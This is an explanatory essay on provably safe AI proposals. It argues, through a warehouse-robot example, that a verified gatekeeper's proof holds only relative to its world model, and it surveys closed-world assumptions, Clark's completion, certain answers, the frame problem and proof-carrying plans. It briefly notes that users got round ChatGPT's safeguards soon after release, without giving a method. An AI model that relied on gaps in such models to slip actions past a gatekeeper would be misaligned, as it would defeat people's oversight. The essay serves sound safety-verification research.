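# Closed-World Assumptions in Provably Safe AI

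## What do provably safe AI proposals promise?

Provably safe AI is a family of research proposals under which a powerful AI system may act only after a machine has checked a mathematical proof that the action is safe. The method comes from formal verification, in which engineers write down exactly what a program must do and then prove that it does so, with software checking each step of the proof. Engineers have mostly used formal verification on programs and chips, and the proposals would extend it to an AI system's actions in the world.

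A proof about a program covers every input, whereas testing, which is how developers mostly judge AI models now, covers only the inputs somebody thought to try. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) notes that evaluators examined ChatGPT for several months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper also compares AI with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a deeper theory of structures.

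The proposals took their present shape in 2023 and 2024. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro argued that proof is the only path to artificial general intelligence that people can control. That November, several researchers with similar plans met at the AI summit at Bletchley Park in England and noticed how much their ideas had converged, Ben Goldhaber recalls in *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. In May 2024, Goldhaber and sixteen others, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, published the joint paper that named the family "guaranteed safe AI". Its lead author, David Dalrymple, was already directing a similar programme at ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the programme later dropped a planned machine-learning effort because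 general AI models had improved faster than expected. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's restatement of May 2026, Ammann considers timely international agreement on the original scheme less likely than before and starts with cybersecurity.

### Three parts and a gatekeeper

A warehouse robot might move between three cells, A, B and C, under the rule that it must never enter an occupied cell. To show that the robot obeys this rule, guaranteed safe AI needs a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

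The world model formally describes how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. The robot's model lists the three cells, the robot's position and some stationary crates, but no people, and it gives the effect of each move. The safety specification formally states which outcomes are acceptable. In this example, it states that the robot must never enter an occupied cell. The verifier proves that the system complies with the specification relative to the world model, or at least bounds the probability that it does not.

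Ordinary program verification often needs a much less detailed description of the surroundings, because its specifications relate inputs to outputs, such as a sensor reading to a motor command. Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that relate inputs to outcomes. Whether a command to drive forward hurts someone depends on who is standing in front of the robot, which can't be determined from the command alone. They also want a model of the surroundings that people can read, so that a regulator can dispute one of its assumptions without having to understand the AI system.

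A gatekeeper sits between the AI system and the robot's motors and lets an action through only if its proof passes verification. The robot's planner proposes a move and supplies a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that the move meets the specification. The gatekeeper checks the certificate against the specification and the model. If any step of the check fails, the robot stays where it is. This arrangement descends from proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in a 1998 thesis. In that scheme, a program comes with a proof that it meets certain requirements, and the recipient can check the proof before running the program. Tegmark and Omohundro would build the gatekeeper's check into secure hardware, so that a drone or a DNA synthesiser could not operate without passing it.

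Nobody has to trust the AI that writes the proof, because a separate program can check it. A valid proof remains valid even if the AI is opaque or hostile. Finding a proof may take an enormous search, but checking one is routine. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for Metamath, a language for formal mathematics. The checker is 300 lines of code, and its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the first full plan for the ARIA programme, relies on the same asymmetry. An advanced AI model searches for the proof, and a simple checker that engineers have formally verified determines whether it is valid.

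The drawback is that a gatekeeper will reject some safe actions. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves this for programs that may run without a time limit. One of its examples is a program that searches the even numbers for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe only if it finds one. The program is harmless exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, and the conjecture was still open when the paper appeared in November 2026, so nobody could supply the certificate. Any sound rulebook of *n* bits fails to certify some compliant program of about *n* bits, so a cleverer rulebook does not remove the problem. These results are for a setting where the surroundings never change and the gatekeeper knows every rule. The harm there is lost work, whereas in the warehouse the gatekeeper allows a move it should have stopped.

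### What the proof is about

Suppose the robot is in cell A, cell B is clear, and the plan is to move to B. In the model, only the robot's moves change which cells are occupied. The robot has not moved yet, so B is still clear when it sets off, the rule permits the move, and the robot does not enter an occupied cell. The gatekeeper finds no mistake in this proof and releases the move, but meanwhile a worker has stepped into B.

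Every line of the proof is as good as it was before. It was a proof about the model, and the model has not changed. A little notation makes the point exact. Let *M* be the set of behaviours (whole courses of events) that the model allows when the robot follows its plan. Let *S* be the set of behaviours that the specification accepts, and let *R* be the set of behaviours that can really occur in the warehouse, written out at whatever level of detail the specification needs. "The system satisfies the specification relative to the model" means that *M* lies inside *S*:

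*M* ⊆ *S*

What the worker cares about is *R* ⊆ *S*. The obvious way to get there is to add a second premise:

*R* ⊆ *M*

If the model allows everything that can happen, and everything the model allows is acceptable, then everything that can happen is acceptable. A model that meets the first premise is called an over-approximation, because it allows every real behaviour and possibly some that never occur. The verifier establishes the second premise. The first is a claim about the physical world, such as a building where people walk around, and nobody can confirm it by rechecking the certificate.

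The worker's step into B is in *R* but not in *M*. It is an unmodeled event, one that can happen in the world but matches no behaviour the model allows. Unmodeled events are not always harmful. If the worker had stepped into C instead, the robot would have rolled into an empty B and nobody would have noticed anything. That safe outcome would have been luck, because the proof did not cover that case either.

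Such conditions are normal in engineering, and a good guarantee states them openly. Nora Ammann, another of the co-authors, gives The Cognitive Revolution the example of a modern bridge with a tiny calculated chance of collapse over the next ten years, "if we don't load it with more than 3 tons". Whoever runs the bridge can put up a sign and turn away heavy lorries. The robot's guarantee also has a condition, that the floor is empty of people, but its designers described only cells, crates and moves in the model. Because the condition is never stated, nobody knows that people must be kept out.

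### Three kinds of error

A certified action can go wrong in several places, and it helps to keep them apart because the repairs have little in common.

An error in the proof means that the gatekeeper has accepted a certificate that does not establish *M* ⊆ *S*. Suppose C holds a crate and the model records it, but a bug in the checker lets through a plan to drive into C. The proposals are strongest against this kind of error, because checkers can be small enough for people to read in full and mathematicians have relied on them for years. Users must still trust the checker and its axioms. Ammann describes the theorems that the ARIA toolkit is meant to store as true "modulo the proof checker and its axioms".

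If the specification is wrong, the proof can still be sound, but *S* will contain outcomes that people would not accept. For example, the robot could park overnight in C and block a fire exit without breaking its only rule, which is to stay out of occupied cells. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026), which proposes attaching compact proofs to the consequential actions of AI agents, acknowledges that a certificate shows that an action satisfies the encoded formal condition but does not show whether that condition reflects the real safety, legal or ethical requirements.

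A gap in the model means that *R* contains behaviours that *M* lacks, as with the worker in B. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) traces part of the uncertainty in such models to missing variables, omitted relations and incorrect structure. It treats safety conclusions as conditional on assumptions about dynamics and operating conditions.

A bad specification is harder to distinguish from a gap in the model than these examples suggest, because the model defines the specification's terms. A person would read "never enter an occupied cell" as protecting the worker, but this model contains only crates and a robot, so "occupied" can only mean "containing a crate or a robot" in the proof. An auditor who read the specification on its own could approve every word and miss the problem.

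Better AI finds proofs faster and can help people draft models and specifications, but a stronger prover working from the robot's model would only prove the same theorem sooner. Ammann expects that as proof search scales up, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and the surrounding assumptions. The programme now funds tools that help people audit both.

### The suspicion

A proof that a warehouse robot's next move is safe covers only the behaviours its model allows. A manager who is told that the move is "proved safe" will probably conclude that nobody will get hit, which the proof does not show. The phrase may lead people to assume that nothing outside the model can happen.

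Some of the founding texts encourage the supposition. Tegmark and Omohundro write that "no matter how superintelligent an AI is, it can't do what's provably impossible", and their examples of provably compliant hardware include a plane that will not fly into buildings. They rely partly on Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement that holds in every situation fitting a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and that a capable enough AI may well find it. But a proof guarantees the property only in situations that fit the axioms. One of the robot's axioms is that only the robot's moves change which cells are occupied, so a warehouse with a worker in it does not fit. Dalrymple describes the gatekeeper as an AI whose job is to "fully understand the real-world interactions and consequences"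 of the system it guards, and wants human teams to audit the models so that they can serve as "ground truth" about the bounds of what might happen.

The strong reading also appears in broader writing about AI security. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, introduces formal verification as a guarantee that systems "behave exactly as intended", but acknowledges a few lines later that it cannot eliminate all risks. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) covers a more limited kind of proof, a cryptographic record that a particular safety filter ran before an AI agent answered. It still warns developers against advertising this record as "proof-of-safety".

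However, the more careful statements make the qualification openly, so it would be unfair to say that the field has overlooked the problem. Dalrymple and colleagues include the words "with respect to the world model" in their definition of a guarantee. They add that the model need not be complete, and they recommend watching the system in operation for signs that the model is wrong. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves include among the unsolved problems how to bound the error in treating a physical device as a computation. In its current call for proposals, in *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA asks for machine-checked proofs of security properties "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions".

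People who know about the qualification can still leave something out. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a household robot whose specification requires that no humans be harmed. The entry for its world model covers the layouts of homes, household tasks and constraints on the robot's behaviour, but not humans. Their sketch of a self-driving car is much more complete, listing other road users, human behaviour, the weather and a backup system. Both sketches are only a few lines long and shouldn't be judged as finished designs. Still, the household robot is in roughly the same position as the warehouse robot. What its verifier could conclude about the people in the house depends on whether it treats things the model never mentions as absent or as unknown. Treating them as absent is the closed-world assumption, under which whatever is not stated or derivable is false.

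## How do databases and logic interpret missing information?

A traveller who finds no direct flight from Vancouver to Toulouse in the timetable will conclude that there isn't one. Timetables don't list routes without flights, so the traveller infers this by assuming that the airline has listed all its flights.

Reiter (1977) introduced the closed-world assumption in a workshop paper, *On Closed World Data Bases*, using an example much like this one. The paper, published as a book chapter in 1978, also describes the opposite convention, the open-world assumption, under which whatever is not stated or derivable is unknown.

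### Adding the negatives

Reiter's rule works on a knowledge base, which is a set of facts and rules. It concerns ground atoms, simple positive statements about named things, such as "a flight goes from Toronto to Vancouver". The rule takes every ground atom that does not follow from the knowledge base *K* and adds its negation:

closed(*K*) = *K* ∪ {¬*P* : *P* is a ground atom that *K* does not entail}

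A closed-world answer has to follow from this enlarged set, and an open-world answer has to follow from *K* alone.

Suppose a timetable covers Toronto, Vancouver and Toulouse but lists only flights from Toronto to Vancouver and back. Three cities make six ordered pairs, so the closed-world assumption adds four negations, one of which is that no flight goes from Vancouver to Toulouse. An airline with 200 cities and 1,000 routes would need 38,800 negations, so timetables leave them implicit.

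Reiter's example is a table showing which of four teachers teach which of three students. Two of the teachers have no entry for student B. If someone asks who does not teach B, the closed-world answer is those two, while the open-world answer is empty because the table doesn't rule out that they also teach B. Reiter found the open-world result counterintuitive and thought the closed-world convention justified in most applications, but warned that it "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented".

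The warehouse robot's knowledge base could consist of two facts and a rule:

- The robot is in A.
- Crate 1 is in C.
- If something is in a cell, that cell is occupied.

The stated facts imply that A and C are occupied, but not that B is. Reiter's closed-world rule therefore adds "B is not occupied", and the planner can now prove that the robot may drive into B. Under the open-world assumption, the planner can prove neither that B is occupied nor that it isn't, so the gatekeeper receives no certificate and the robot stays in A.

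The added line rules out workers in B as well as crates, although the knowledge base never mentions workers. If anything in a cell makes that cell occupied, and B is not occupied, then B contains nothing.

Reiter also proved that the two conventions give the same answers to simple positive questions, such as which cells are occupied, as long as closing the knowledge base does not produce a contradiction. Their answers can differ on questions that involve negation. Safety specifications consist largely of negative requirements (no collision, no entry into an occupied cell), so the choice of convention matters more in a safety proof than in most uses of a database.

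### Contradictions and withdrawn conclusions

Suppose crate 2 arrives and the warehouse records only that it is in cell B or cell C. Neither "crate 2 is in B" nor "crate 2 is in C" follows from this record, so Reiter's rule adds the negation of each. The knowledge base now contradicts itself, because it entails that the crate is in one of the two cells and also that it is in neither.

This contradiction is worse than a wrong answer because in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction. The planner could prove that every cell is clear, including the one that contains crate 1. Under the open-world assumption, the same record causes no contradiction. The crate is in B or C, and the knowledge base doesn't determine which.

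Reiter showed that a consistent knowledge base stays consistent under the rule if it is Horn, meaning that no statement in it offers a choice between positive conclusions. Lists of facts and simple if-then rules qualify, including the robot's. But a single report that a crate is in one of two bays can make a knowledge base inconsistent under the original rule. Logicians later devised more cautious versions that assume neither atom is false in a case like crate 2's.

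Reiter also proved that deleting all the explicitly negative statements from a consistent Horn knowledge base changes no closed-world answer. If a worker inspects B and enters "B is not occupied", the entry is redundant, because the closed-world rule would have added it anyway. The robot's planner therefore gets the same answer whether a worker has found B empty or nobody has inspected it.

New facts can also overturn closed-world conclusions. If someone adds the fact that crate 2 is in B, it follows that B is occupied, and the rule no longer adds that it isn't. This makes closed-world reasoning non-monotonic, whereas ordinary logic is monotonic, meaning that new premises never remove an old conclusion. Poole and Mackworth, in the textbook section *5.7 Complete Knowledge Assumption*, illustrate this with an agent choosing a holiday resort. With no information about a beach, the agent concludes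 that the resort is away from one. When it learns that the resort is on a beach, it drops that conclusion and infers that guests can swim. It withdraws the inference about swimming when it learns that the beach is in an enclosed bay near a big city, and restores it when it learns that the bay is in British Columbia.

This behaviour is sensible when planning a holiday. But a safety certificate that contains such a step is valid only for the list as it was when the planner searched it, so a gatekeeper would have to check the proof and also confirm that the list has not changed.

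### Negation as failure

To apply Reiter's rule, a program needs some way to find out what a knowledge base does not entail. Prolog, a programming language from the 1970s whose programs consist of facts and rules, uses a method called negation as failure. To establish "not *P*", it searches for a proof of *P*, and if every attempt fails, it accepts "not *P*".

On its face this is a dubious inference, since failing to prove something is different from refuting it. Clark (1978), in *Negation as Failure*, justified it by arguing that a set of rules implicitly stands for something stronger, a "completed" database. Someone who writes down rules for *P* usually means that these are the only ways for *P* to be true. Clark's completion makes this explicit by replacing "if" with "if and only if". If the rules for *P* are "*P* if *B*₁", "*P* if *B*₂" and so on up to *B*ₙ, their completion is

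*P* ↔ *B*₁ ∨ *B*₂ ∨ … ∨ *B*ₙ

In Clark's completion of a logic program, an atom with no rules is equivalent to "false". Clark showed that every negative conclusion reached by negation as failure follows from the completion by ordinary logic.

In the warehouse, the completion of the two facts about location is

*x* is in *y* ↔ (*x* = robot and *y* = A) or (*x* = crate 1 and *y* = C)

The original facts gave the positions of two things. The completed version adds that these are the only cases of something being in a cell. Nothing can be in B, because neither case on the right has *y* = B.

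Clark's completion and Reiter's rule agree on simple lists, but they can differ when rules are circular. Suppose the only rules about blocking are that cell B is blocked if cell C is blocked and that C is blocked if B is blocked. Neither cell can be proved blocked from the knowledge base, so under Reiter's rule both are free. The completion entails only that they are both blocked or both free. A Prolog program would alternate between the two rules forever. Circular rules that include a "not" can even make the completion contradictory, as "the alarm is on if the alarm is not on" does. Poole and Mackworth therefore restrict themselves to knowledge bases without circular rules, where the completion is always consistent and gives every atom exactly one truth value.

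### Which things exist, and which are the same

The argument that nothing is in B is incomplete because it assumes that B and C are different cells. If two departments have labelled the same bay "B" and "C", then crate 1 is in B, even though every recorded fact is still correct.

Poole and Mackworth give a similar example in *15.9 Complete Knowledge Assumption*, with a completed list of three students, Huan, Manpreet and Karan. To derive that Kim is not a student, a prover needs the premise that Kim is not another name for Huan, Manpreet or Karan. The unique name assumption supplies this premise by stipulating that different names always refer to different things.

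Reiter (1984), in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Relational Database Theory*, brought these assumptions together in an account of relational databases, the kind that store information in tables, as theories in logic. Besides the closed-world assumption and unique names, the account uses domain closure. In an abstract for an earlier version, Reiter (1981), in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*, explained domain closure as the assumption that the individuals in the database are "all and only the existing individuals". With *e*₁ to *e*ₙ as the names in the database, the two additional closures are

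domain closure: ∀*x* (*x* = *e*₁ ∨ *x* = *e*₂ ∨ … ∨ *x* = *e*ₙ)

unique names: *e*ᵢ ≠ *e*ⱼ whenever *i* ≠ *j*

*Logic and Databases* (Gallaire, Minker and Nicolas, 1984) gives an example that uses all three assumptions. A database lists Jean and Paul as full professors, André as an associate professor and Pierre as an assistant professor. If a user asks who is not a full professor, any database system will return André and Pierre. The domain closure assumption limits the candidates to the four people in the database. The unique names assumption ensures that Pierre is neither Jean nor Paul. Under the closed-world assumption, Pierre is therefore not a full professor, because the database doesn't list him as one. The same steps work for André.

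With all these axioms, the theory has exactly one model, up to a change of labels. That model is the database itself, so nothing remains unknown. Gallaire and colleagues add that every database system implicitly worked under these assumptions, but people understood them clearly only after logicians wrote them out.

How much domain closure matters to the robot depends on how the engineers record facts. Suppose the knowledge base contains only the locations of objects and has no term for "occupied". Reiter's rule then adds "the robot is not in B" and "crate 1 is not in B". To conclude that "nothing is in B", the planner also needs domain closure, the assumption that no other objects exist. Clark's completion supports the same conclusion without domain closure, because the completed formula covers every *x*, named or not. Domain closure also implies that there are no workers anywhere, whereas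 the other closures imply at most that there are none in cell B.

### The open world of the web

Description logics are a family of logics for describing classes of things and the relations between them. OWL, the Web Ontology Language, builds on them and lets people publish such descriptions online. Both follow the open-world assumption. In OWL, a missing fact is unknown, and it counts as false only if its negation follows from the stated information.

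OWL also doesn't assume that different names refer to different things. Two names may refer to the same thing unless the data include a statement that they differ, and OWL has constructs for stating that things are different or the same. Suppose a rule allows at most one crate per cell, and the data place both crate 1 and crate 7 in cell C. A database system would report a violation, but an OWL reasoner would conclude that crate 1 and crate 7 are the same crate. Or suppose every cell must have an inspector, and the data list none for cell B. A database check would report the omission, but an OWL reasoner would infer that B has an inspector whose identity is unknown.

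Both inferences make sense on the web, where strangers publish incomplete data and choose their own names for things, but they make it harder to check that a form has no empty fields. SHACL, a language for such checks on web data, seems to need the closed-world assumption, and the mismatch has caused some controversy. *Towards A More Reasonable Semantic Web* (2024) argues that Reiter's 1977 paper had already settled the matter, because users can pick the semantics they want and convert between the two.

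The same paper points out that mathematicians normally work in open-world logic. The proof checkers that Tegmark and Omohundro want to rely on also use it. Such a checker won't infer that B is clear just because no line puts anything there. If a safety proof depends on a closed list, its premises or definitions must include the closure, where an auditor who knows what to look for can find it.

### Certain answers

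Under the open-world assumption many worlds are compatible with the same data. A certain answer is an answer that is true in every complete world consistent with the incomplete data. Libkin (2015), in *How to Define Certain Answers*, gives the standard definition, for a query *Q* on an incomplete database *D*:

cert(*Q*, *D*) = ⋂ {*Q*(*D*′) : *D*′ ∈ ⟦*D*⟧}

Here ⟦*D*⟧ is the set of complete databases that *D* could stand for, and the formula gives the answers that the query returns on all of them. Under closed-world semantics, ⟦*D*⟧ contains only the databases obtained by filling in any blanks in *D* with actual values. Under open-world semantics, it also contains the databases obtained by then adding any further rows.

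Let *D* be the table with two rows, "robot, A" and "crate 1, C", and let the query ask which of the cells A, B and C are clear. *D* has no blanks, so under closed-world semantics the only complete world is *D* itself, and

cert(*Q*, *D*) = {B}

Under open-world semantics there are infinitely many complete worlds. In *D* itself the answer is {B}. It is still {B} if we add a worker in A, but if we add a worker in B, the answer is the empty set. The intersection is therefore

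cert(*Q*, *D*) = {B} ∩ {B} ∩ ∅ ∩ … = ∅

A query for the occupied cells would return {A, C} under both conventions, because adding rows can't remove the robot or the crate.

If we add a row for crate 2 with a blank for its cell, and the crate must be in A, B or C, there are three complete worlds even under closed-world semantics. The query "which cells are clear?" returns {B} if crate 2 is in A or C, and ∅ if it is in B, so B is no longer a certain answer. Closed-world semantics can therefore represent missing information if someone has marked it with a blank, but they treat an unmarked gap as a "no". Unmodeled events are often ones that nobody thought of, so nobody will have left a blank for them.

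One can also ask for possible answers, which hold in at least one complete world. *Query-driven Data Completeness Management* (Razniewski's doctoral thesis, 2014) treats a query as complete when its certain and possible answers coincide. Under closed-world semantics, both are {B} for the two-row table, so the planner can proceed. Under open-world semantics, B is a possible answer but not a certain one, and this difference identifies the cell that someone should inspect.

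Rules can turn possible answers into certain ones. In *Conjunctive Query Containment and Answering under Description Logics Constraints*, the complete worlds must contain the data and satisfy a set of general rules. If one rule is that locked cells are empty, and the data include the fact that B is locked, then no complete world has a worker in B. B is therefore certainly clear without any closed-world assumption. Somebody has to defend the claim that locked cells are empty, but people can test it.

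For queries in full first-order logic, Libkin reports that computing certain answers is coNP-complete under closed-world semantics, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Under open-world semantics it is undecidable, so no algorithm can handle every query. Queries that avoid both "not" and "for all" are much easier because, under either convention, one can run them on the incomplete table as usual and discard any result rows that contain blanks.

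Libkin also thinks that the standard definition is often wrong. Suppose someone asks for the whole table after crate 2 has arrived. No single row for crate 2 appears in all three complete worlds, so the intersection contains only the robot and crate 1. Someone who reads this result as a closed list will wrongly conclude that there is no crate 2. Libkin would keep the information that crate 2 is in some cell. More generally, a result that is correct under one convention can be false when read under the other.

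### Why anyone would choose either

The closed-world and open-world assumptions are both still in use because each suits a different kind of data. In *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023) recommend the closed-world assumption for data such as a company's employees and orders, a university's students and the membership of major sports leagues. They recommend the open-world assumption where a complete list is unrealistic or unwanted, such as a list of every American in a general knowledge base.

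Razniewski and colleagues use a small knowledge base about Marie Curie as their running example. It doesn't include Australian citizenship, so if asked whether Curie was an Australian citizen, a system would answer "no" under the closed-world assumption and "unknown" under the open-world assumption. "No" is correct and more helpful. But the sample data also omit Curie's Nobel Prize in Chemistry, so a closed-world system would wrongly answer "no" when asked whether she won it. The open-world assumption avoids this mistake, but they point out that a system that stores only positive facts can then never answer "no".

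In the closed-world examples, the record helps to create the fact, so there is little room for facts without records. Nobody becomes a student at a university without formally signing up, and a scheduled flight exists because the airline has scheduled it. Physical events, however, can happen without a record. A worker can step into cell B without registering first, so B's absence from the list of occupied cells is poor evidence that it is clear.

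The effect of the closed-world assumption also depends on which list it is applied to. In Poole and Mackworth's example of an electrical system, users report only the switches that are up, and the system takes all the others to be down. The designer could instead have made "up" the default. Likewise, the warehouse could list the cells that a sensor has just found clear, instead of the occupied ones. The same assumption would then make any unlisted cell "not clear", and the robot would stay where it is instead of moving towards the worker. The robot would do less work, and its safety would depend on the sensor and on how quickly entries expire, which seem better to rely on than the completeness of an inventory.

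There are also compromises. A database can treat some of its lists as complete and others as possibly incomplete, or it can assign each missing fact a probability.

A closure assumption is a claim that a list is complete, whether the list contains facts, objects, causes of change or hypotheses. The closure assumptions in the table below all describe the warehouse at a single moment. A plan covers a period of time, so it also needs the assumption that the list of causes of change is complete.

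| Convention | What it declares complete | Consequence in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-world assumption | The facts: every true ground atom is in the knowledge base or follows from it | B is not occupied |
| Clark's completion | The rules: a statement is true only if one of its rules makes it true | The robot in A and crate 1 in C are the only cases of anything being in a cell |
| Domain closure | The objects: everything that exists has a name in the knowledge base | There are no workers |
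| Unique names | The aliases: there are none, so different names mean different things | B and C are different cells |
| Open-world assumption | Nothing | Whether B is occupied is unknown |

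## Does a proof-carrying plan assume that nothing else happens?

Proof-carrying code, the scheme from which the gatekeeper descends, already relies on an assumption about what can cause change. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) applied the scheme to an operating system's kernel, the core program that controls a computer. The kernel's safety policy is public, and each program must carry a proof that it obeys the policy. Necula notes in *Proof-Carrying Code* that the host needs no cryptography or outside authority because it can check the proof itself.

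In the 1996 paper's section *Defining a Safety Policy*, such a policy has three parts. The first is a procedure that computes a logical formula from the program's code. If the formula is provable, the program is safe. The second is a set of axioms for proving the formula. The third is a precondition describing how the host will call the program.

The policy therefore contains a model of the machine, because computing such a formula requires assuming what each instruction does. For example, the model assumes that an instruction that writes to one memory address leaves all the others unchanged. If another device could write to the same memory while the program ran, a valid proof would no longer guarantee safety. On a computer this assumption is fairly good, because chip designers work to make it true and the kernel can keep other programs out. A warehouse robot's plan needs a similar assumption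 about a building, which is harder to justify because people can walk in.

### What stays the same

In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the world as a series of situations, with each action leading from one situation to the next. An engineer using this approach might write that after the robot moves from A to B, it is in B. But it doesn't follow that crate 1 is still in C, because a logical theory contains no general principle that things stay put. The difficulty of stating what an action leaves unchanged is called the frame problem.

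One could write a separate "frame axiom" for every fact that an action leaves alone. With 100 kinds of action and 100 kinds of fact, this could take 20,000 axioms, because each pairing of an action with a fact needs one axiom for the fact staying true and another for it staying false. In *Proof-Carrying Plans*, Hill, Komendantskaya and Petrick (2020) note that writing all these axioms becomes infeasible as systems grow. STRIPS, a robot planner from 1971, replaced them with the rule that anything not in an action's list of effects stays the same. PDDL, the standard language for describing planning problems, has the same rule.

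The frame assumption is that an action makes only the changes listed in its description. It concerns only the action's own effects. If a forklift moves crate 1 during the drive to B, the frame assumption still holds for the drive, because the driving didn't move the crate. However, a STRIPS planner computes each new state by applying only the effects of the plan's next action. It therefore also relies on a closure assumption that only the plan's own actions cause change.

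### Conditions that nobody lists

A related difficulty is that any list of the conditions an action needs will leave something out, however long it is. The robot's model requires B to be clear before a move to B, but the move also requires a charged battery, working wheels and a floor that isn't covered in oil. McCarthy named this the qualification problem. The usual example is a car that won't start because someone has put a potato in the exhaust pipe, which no engineer would think to rule out in the list.

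Language models now write some of these descriptions, which makes omissions harder to notice. *Planning in the LLM Era* (Katz, Kokel et al., 2026) reports that most systems for turning ordinary text into PDDL check syntax with a standard validator but rarely address missing preconditions or unintended side effects. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi et al., 2025), GPT-5 translated plans into formal models, and a model checker tested them. In the 93% of cases with a usable verdict, the checker correctly classified 96% of the plans as valid or invalid. But some of the formal models passed verification without fully reflecting the original plan's meaning.

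McCarthy's response to the qualification problem was circumscription, which he published in 1980. An engineer writes that the move succeeds unless something about it is abnormal, and then assumes that as few things are abnormal as the known facts allow. If *T*(Ab) is a theory that uses the predicate Ab for "abnormal", its circumscription is

Circ(*T*; Ab) = *T*(Ab) ∧ ¬∃*P* (*T*(*P*) ∧ *P* < Ab)

Here *P* < Ab means that Ab applies to everything that *P* applies to and to at least one other thing. *P* may apply to nothing. The right-hand part rules out any smaller set of abnormal things that would also fit the theory. If nobody has reported a fault, the planner can conclude that the move will succeed, and it withdraws the conclusion if a report arrives.

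Circumscription can also minimise other predicates, and it can handle the record that crate 2 is in B or C, which made Reiter's closed-world rule contradictory. If the engineer minimises "is in", both possibilities remain and there is no contradiction. But minimising "occupied" is dangerous if a cell can hold two crates. Crate 1 already occupies C, so the fewest cells are occupied when crate 2 is in C as well. The planner then concludes that B is clear, although the record contains no evidence that crate 2 is in C rather than B.

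In the 1980s, Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott found that circumscription also has trouble with change. In their example, someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a man called Fred. If we treat every change as abnormal and minimise abnormality, two stories remain possible. In one, the gun stays loaded and Fred dies. In the other, the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and Fred lives. Each story contains an abnormal change that the other lacks, so minimising abnormality rules out neither, and we can't conclude that Fred dies. Logicians treated the second story as a mistake that the formalism should exclude, since nobody in the example unloads the gun. But that story is the interesting one for someone checking a safety proof, because the gun became unloaded without any action in the plan causing it.

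### Reiter's axiom for change

In 1991, Reiter proposed a solution in ordinary logic, with no minimising. For each fact *F* that can change, the engineer collects every way an action can make *F* true into a condition γ⁺ and every way an action can make it false into a condition γ⁻. The successor-state axiom for *F* is then

*F*(do(*a*, *s*)) ↔ γ⁺(*a*, *s*) ∨ (*F*(*s*) ∧ ¬γ⁻(*a*, *s*))

where do(*a*, *s*) is the situation that results from doing action *a* in situation *s*. So *F* is true after an action if the action made it true, or if it was true already and the action didn't make it false. The step from "if" to "if and only if" is the one Clark took for databases, but here it closes a list of causes.

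In the warehouse, move(*x*, *y*) means that the robot drives from cell *x* to a different cell *y*, and the crates never move. The axiom for "cell B is clear" is

Clear(B, do(*a*, *s*)) ↔ ∃*y* (*a* = move(B, *y*)) ∨ (Clear(B, *s*) ∧ ¬∃*x* (*a* = move(*x*, B)))

B is clear after an action if the robot has just left it, or if it was clear before and the robot has not just entered it. If the action is "wait", the right-hand side reduces to Clear(B, *s*), so a clear cell stays clear however long the robot waits.

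Reiter's method needs far fewer axioms than writing out frame axioms. For 100 kinds of fact and 100 kinds of action, it needs 100 successor-state axioms and 100 precondition axioms. It also states the closure explicitly, so an auditor can object to it. Reiter closes the list of preconditions similarly, by stating that an action is possible if and only if the listed conditions are true. This handles the qualification problem by assuming no further qualifications exist.

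Suppose an auditor objects, and the engineers add an action in which a worker steps into B, extending the axiom so that this action also makes B not clear. The robot's proof still goes through, because it is about the situation do(move(A, B), *s*), which by definition results from the robot's move alone in *s*. To cover the worker, the proof has to hold for every sequence in which workers' steps may come before or between the robot's actions. In one of these, the worker enters B first, so the move is not possible and the planner gets no certificate. Even with a complete list of causes, the proof must therefore also allow those causes to operate while the plan is running.

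### A logic for checking plans

Hill, Komendantskaya and Petrick's logic applies the idea of proof-carrying code to planning. They wanted a check on planners because no mainstream planner had been fully verified, and even well-understood planning algorithms sometimes produce incorrect plans. An ordinary planner searches for a plan, and a script then writes a proof that the plan works. Agda, a programming language whose compiler can check proofs, checks the proof. Agda can then compile the plan into a program that engineers could load onto a robot.

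The logic describes a state by marking facts with + for true or − for false. A state may not mark the same fact both ways. A statement in the logic has the form

Γ ⊢ {*P*} ⇝ {*Q*} | *f*

and means that, given the action descriptions in Γ, plan *f* leads from state *P* to state *Q*. Suppose the robot must pick up a parcel in A and then drive to B. Γ contains two descriptions:

- load: {robot in A +, loaded −} ⇝ {robot in A +, loaded +}
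- move from A to B: {robot in A +, B clear +} ⇝ {robot in A −, robot in B +, A clear +, B clear −}

The safety rule, never to enter an occupied cell, is in the precondition "B clear +". The proof has five lines:

1. {robot in A +, loaded −} ⇝ {robot in A +, loaded +} | load
2. {robot in A +, loaded −, B clear +} ⇝ {robot in A +, loaded +, B clear +} | load
3. {robot in A +, B clear +} ⇝ {robot in A −, robot in B +, A clear +, B clear −} | move
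4. {robot in A +, loaded −, B clear +} ⇝ {robot in A −, robot in B +, A clear +, B clear −} | load; move
5. {robot in A +, loaded −, B clear +} ⇝ {robot in B +} | load; move; shrink

Lines 1 and 3 copy the descriptions from Γ, using the rule for applying an action. Line 4 uses the composition rule, which joins two plans if the state after the first contains everything the second requires. Line 5 drops the facts that the goal doesn't mention. (A further rule, which this proof doesn't need, adds facts to the starting state.)

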